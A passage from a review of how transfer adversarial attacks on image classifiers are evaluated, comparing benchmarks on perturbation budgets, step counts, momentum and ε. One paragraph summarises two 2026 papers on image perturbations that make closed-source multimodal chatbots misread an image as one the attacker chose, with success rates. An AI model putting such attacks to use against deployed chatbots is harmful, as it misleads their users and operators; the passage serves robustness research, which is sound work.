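An attack with a higher transfer rate under the same ℓ∞ budget may therefore be using more of the budget rather than choosing better directions. If ℓ∞ is the attacker's only limit, using the whole budget is legitimate, and PGD's failure to do so is a weakness. But Chen and colleagues argue that the resulting larger ℓ2 distance makes the change more visible, which the ℓ∞ budget was meant to prevent.

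The third test matched the attacks at an RMSE of 15, which is so close to the maximum of 16 that they had little room to spread their changes differently. Matching them at 7 or 10 might have produced larger differences between them.

The results in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) suggest that ℓ2 distance is only part of the explanation. The researchers tested 23 transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They report PSNR, a logarithmic form of mean squared error, from which we can calculate an approximate RMSE. The surrogate in the table is a ResNet-50.

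| Attack | Approximate RMSE | Success on Inception v3 | Success on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 43.6% | 79.6% |
| MI (adds momentum) | 14.6 | 55.8% | 85.7% |
| DI (randomly resizes and pads the image before computing gradients) | 10.2 | 69.8% | 99.0% |
| FIA (disrupts important features inside the network) | 12.0 | 88.4% | 97.5% |
| CDA (uses a trained image generator) | 15.7 | 97.8% | 99.2% |

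DI transfers far better than PGD, although its ℓ2 distance is less than 2% larger. MI's distance is about 46% larger than PGD's, but its transfer improves less than DI's. Chen and colleagues' finding may therefore apply mainly to attacks that differ only in their optimiser. Some of DI's lead may also come from extra computation, because it averaged gradients over five altered copies of the image at each step.

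### The same settings for similar attacks

Zhao and colleagues object to two habits in papers on transfer attacks. Authors often add a new attack A to an old attack B and compare the combination with B alone, which doesn't show whether A is better than B. Authors also compare attacks that average gradients over several copies of the image with older ones that use a single copy. Each copy needs its own gradient, so five copies take about five times as much computation per step.

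To correct this, Zhao and colleagues stripped five input-altering attacks down to their core ideas and gave each the same number of input copies. DI, one of the two oldest, always performed best, and Admix, the newest, performed very poorly.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a different order in their benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested them with the same ℓ∞ budget, step size and number of steps, while the other settings depended on the attack. The table gives success rates from both studies for a ResNet-50 surrogate and an Inception v3 victim, with ε = 16/255.

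| Attack | Published | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 2019 | 69.8% | 57.1% |
| TI (shifts the image) | 2019 | 63.0% | 38.9% |
| SI (rescales pixel values) | 2020 | 61.8% | 52.1% |
| VT (samples gradients at nearby points) | 2021 | 67.1% | 57.3% |
| Admix (mixes in other images) | 2021 | 53.4% | 67.7% |

Admix moves from last place to first. The number of copies is a plausible reason, but Wang and colleagues also used ten steps with momentum, while Zhao and colleagues used 50 steps without it. Neither ranking is wrong, but only Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks' core ideas with equal numbers of copies.

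### More steps can make transfer worse

In a white-box attack, extra steps seldom hurt, because the attacker can test each point on the target model and keep the best. A transfer attacker can test points only on the surrogate model, so extra steps may keep improving the examples against the surrogate while making them less effective against the target.

In Wang and colleagues' results, iterative gradient sign succeeded more often than the one-step attack on the ResNet-50 surrogate (99.6% of images versus 49.2%) but less often on a VGG-16 victim (36.5% versus 54.6%). The one-step attack's larger ℓ2 distance may partly explain its higher success rate on the victim.

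However, more steps don't always reduce transfer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared one-step and five-step attacks on pairs of ImageNet models. With five steps, success against ResNet-18 fell from 35.5% to 26.8% when the surrogate was VGG-13, but rose from 49.3% to 63.8% when it was DenseNet-121. An experiment with one surrogate could therefore show that more steps reduce transfer or that they increase it.

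Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer success against the number of steps. The three momentum attacks they tested reached their best results within ten steps, and further steps either didn't help or reduced success. NI, which looks ahead using all previous gradients, was more successful at first, but PI, which uses only the latest gradient, overtook it as the number of steps grew.

Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in BlackboxBench. Most transfer attacks came close to their best results by 50 steps and then levelled off. MI, NI, PI and a newer momentum attack called CWA did best at ten steps and got worse after that. Running every attack for ten steps would stop many of the other attacks too early, while 50 steps would weaken the momentum attacks.

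Zheng and colleagues blame the accumulated gradients. In a common version of momentum, the attack follows the sign of the sum of all past gradients. If one pixel's gradient is positive for 40 steps and then becomes equally negative, the sum takes another 40 steps to return to zero. Until then, the attack keeps pushing the pixel the wrong way. Using smaller steps (for MI, NI and PI) or regularly resetting the momentum (for CWA) brought the 50-step results close to or above the ten-step ones, which supports this explanation.

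Two 2026 papers on attacks against commercial chatbots that accept images reach different conclusions about running the attack for more steps. Both attacks alter an image so that the chatbot interprets it as a different image that the attacker chose. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, average success rose from 29.0% at 50 steps to 60.0% at 300 and 62.3% at 500. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, average success peaked at 85.5% at 300 steps, fell to 82.5% at 400 and recovered to 84.5% at 500. This second test used 100 image pairs on each of six chatbots, so the gap between 300 and 500 steps is only six successes out of 600 and may be chance.

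### Some transfer attacks need a larger ε

The choice of ε can also change the ranking. Zheng and colleagues found that most transfer attacks gained about equally as ε increased, but FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA depended on it much more, doing very well at large ε and losing more than the others at small ε. These four attacks are designed to replace the features that identify the image's class with features of something else, which takes a larger change than moving the image into a similar class. In one example with a picture of a dam, the LGV attack needed only a small ε to change the model's answer to "groyne", a similar structure. IAA changed the answer to "bubble", but only once the bubble-like patterns were strong enough.

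This matters more as tests become stricter. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a shift from the older 16/255 standard towards 8/255 and 4/255. A ranking made at 16/255 may therefore place attacks such as FIA too high for current tests.

### What recent benchmarks control

Recent evaluations have only partly adopted these controls. Wang and colleagues test at a single ε, with ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, and score attacks by success rate alone. Comparing attacks under shared settings still reveals some weak claims. For example, the newer attacks AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM had average success rates of 36.3% and 39.9%, well below the 52.7% of VT combined with momentum. But VT also computes extra gradients at each step, so its lead may come partly from the added computation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge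 the general problem and ask future papers to report how much computation their attacks use.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tests seven transfer attacks on medical images at five ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, which can reveal attacks that do well only at a large ε. The two chatbot papers vary the number of steps only for their own attacks, so their results don't show whether a competing attack would have done better with a different number.

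Other papers still treat the original settings as fair. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives each older attack the settings from its own paper, so MI runs for ten steps and LinBP for 300. This keeps MI from running too long, but it doesn't equalise computation. *RobustBlack* likewise kept most settings at their library defaults.

Wang and colleagues also warn that some studies test adversarial examples as unrounded numbers, although a real target usually receives an image file. They recommend saving each example as a PNG or JPG before testing it, so that the success rate accounts for any loss from rounding or compression.
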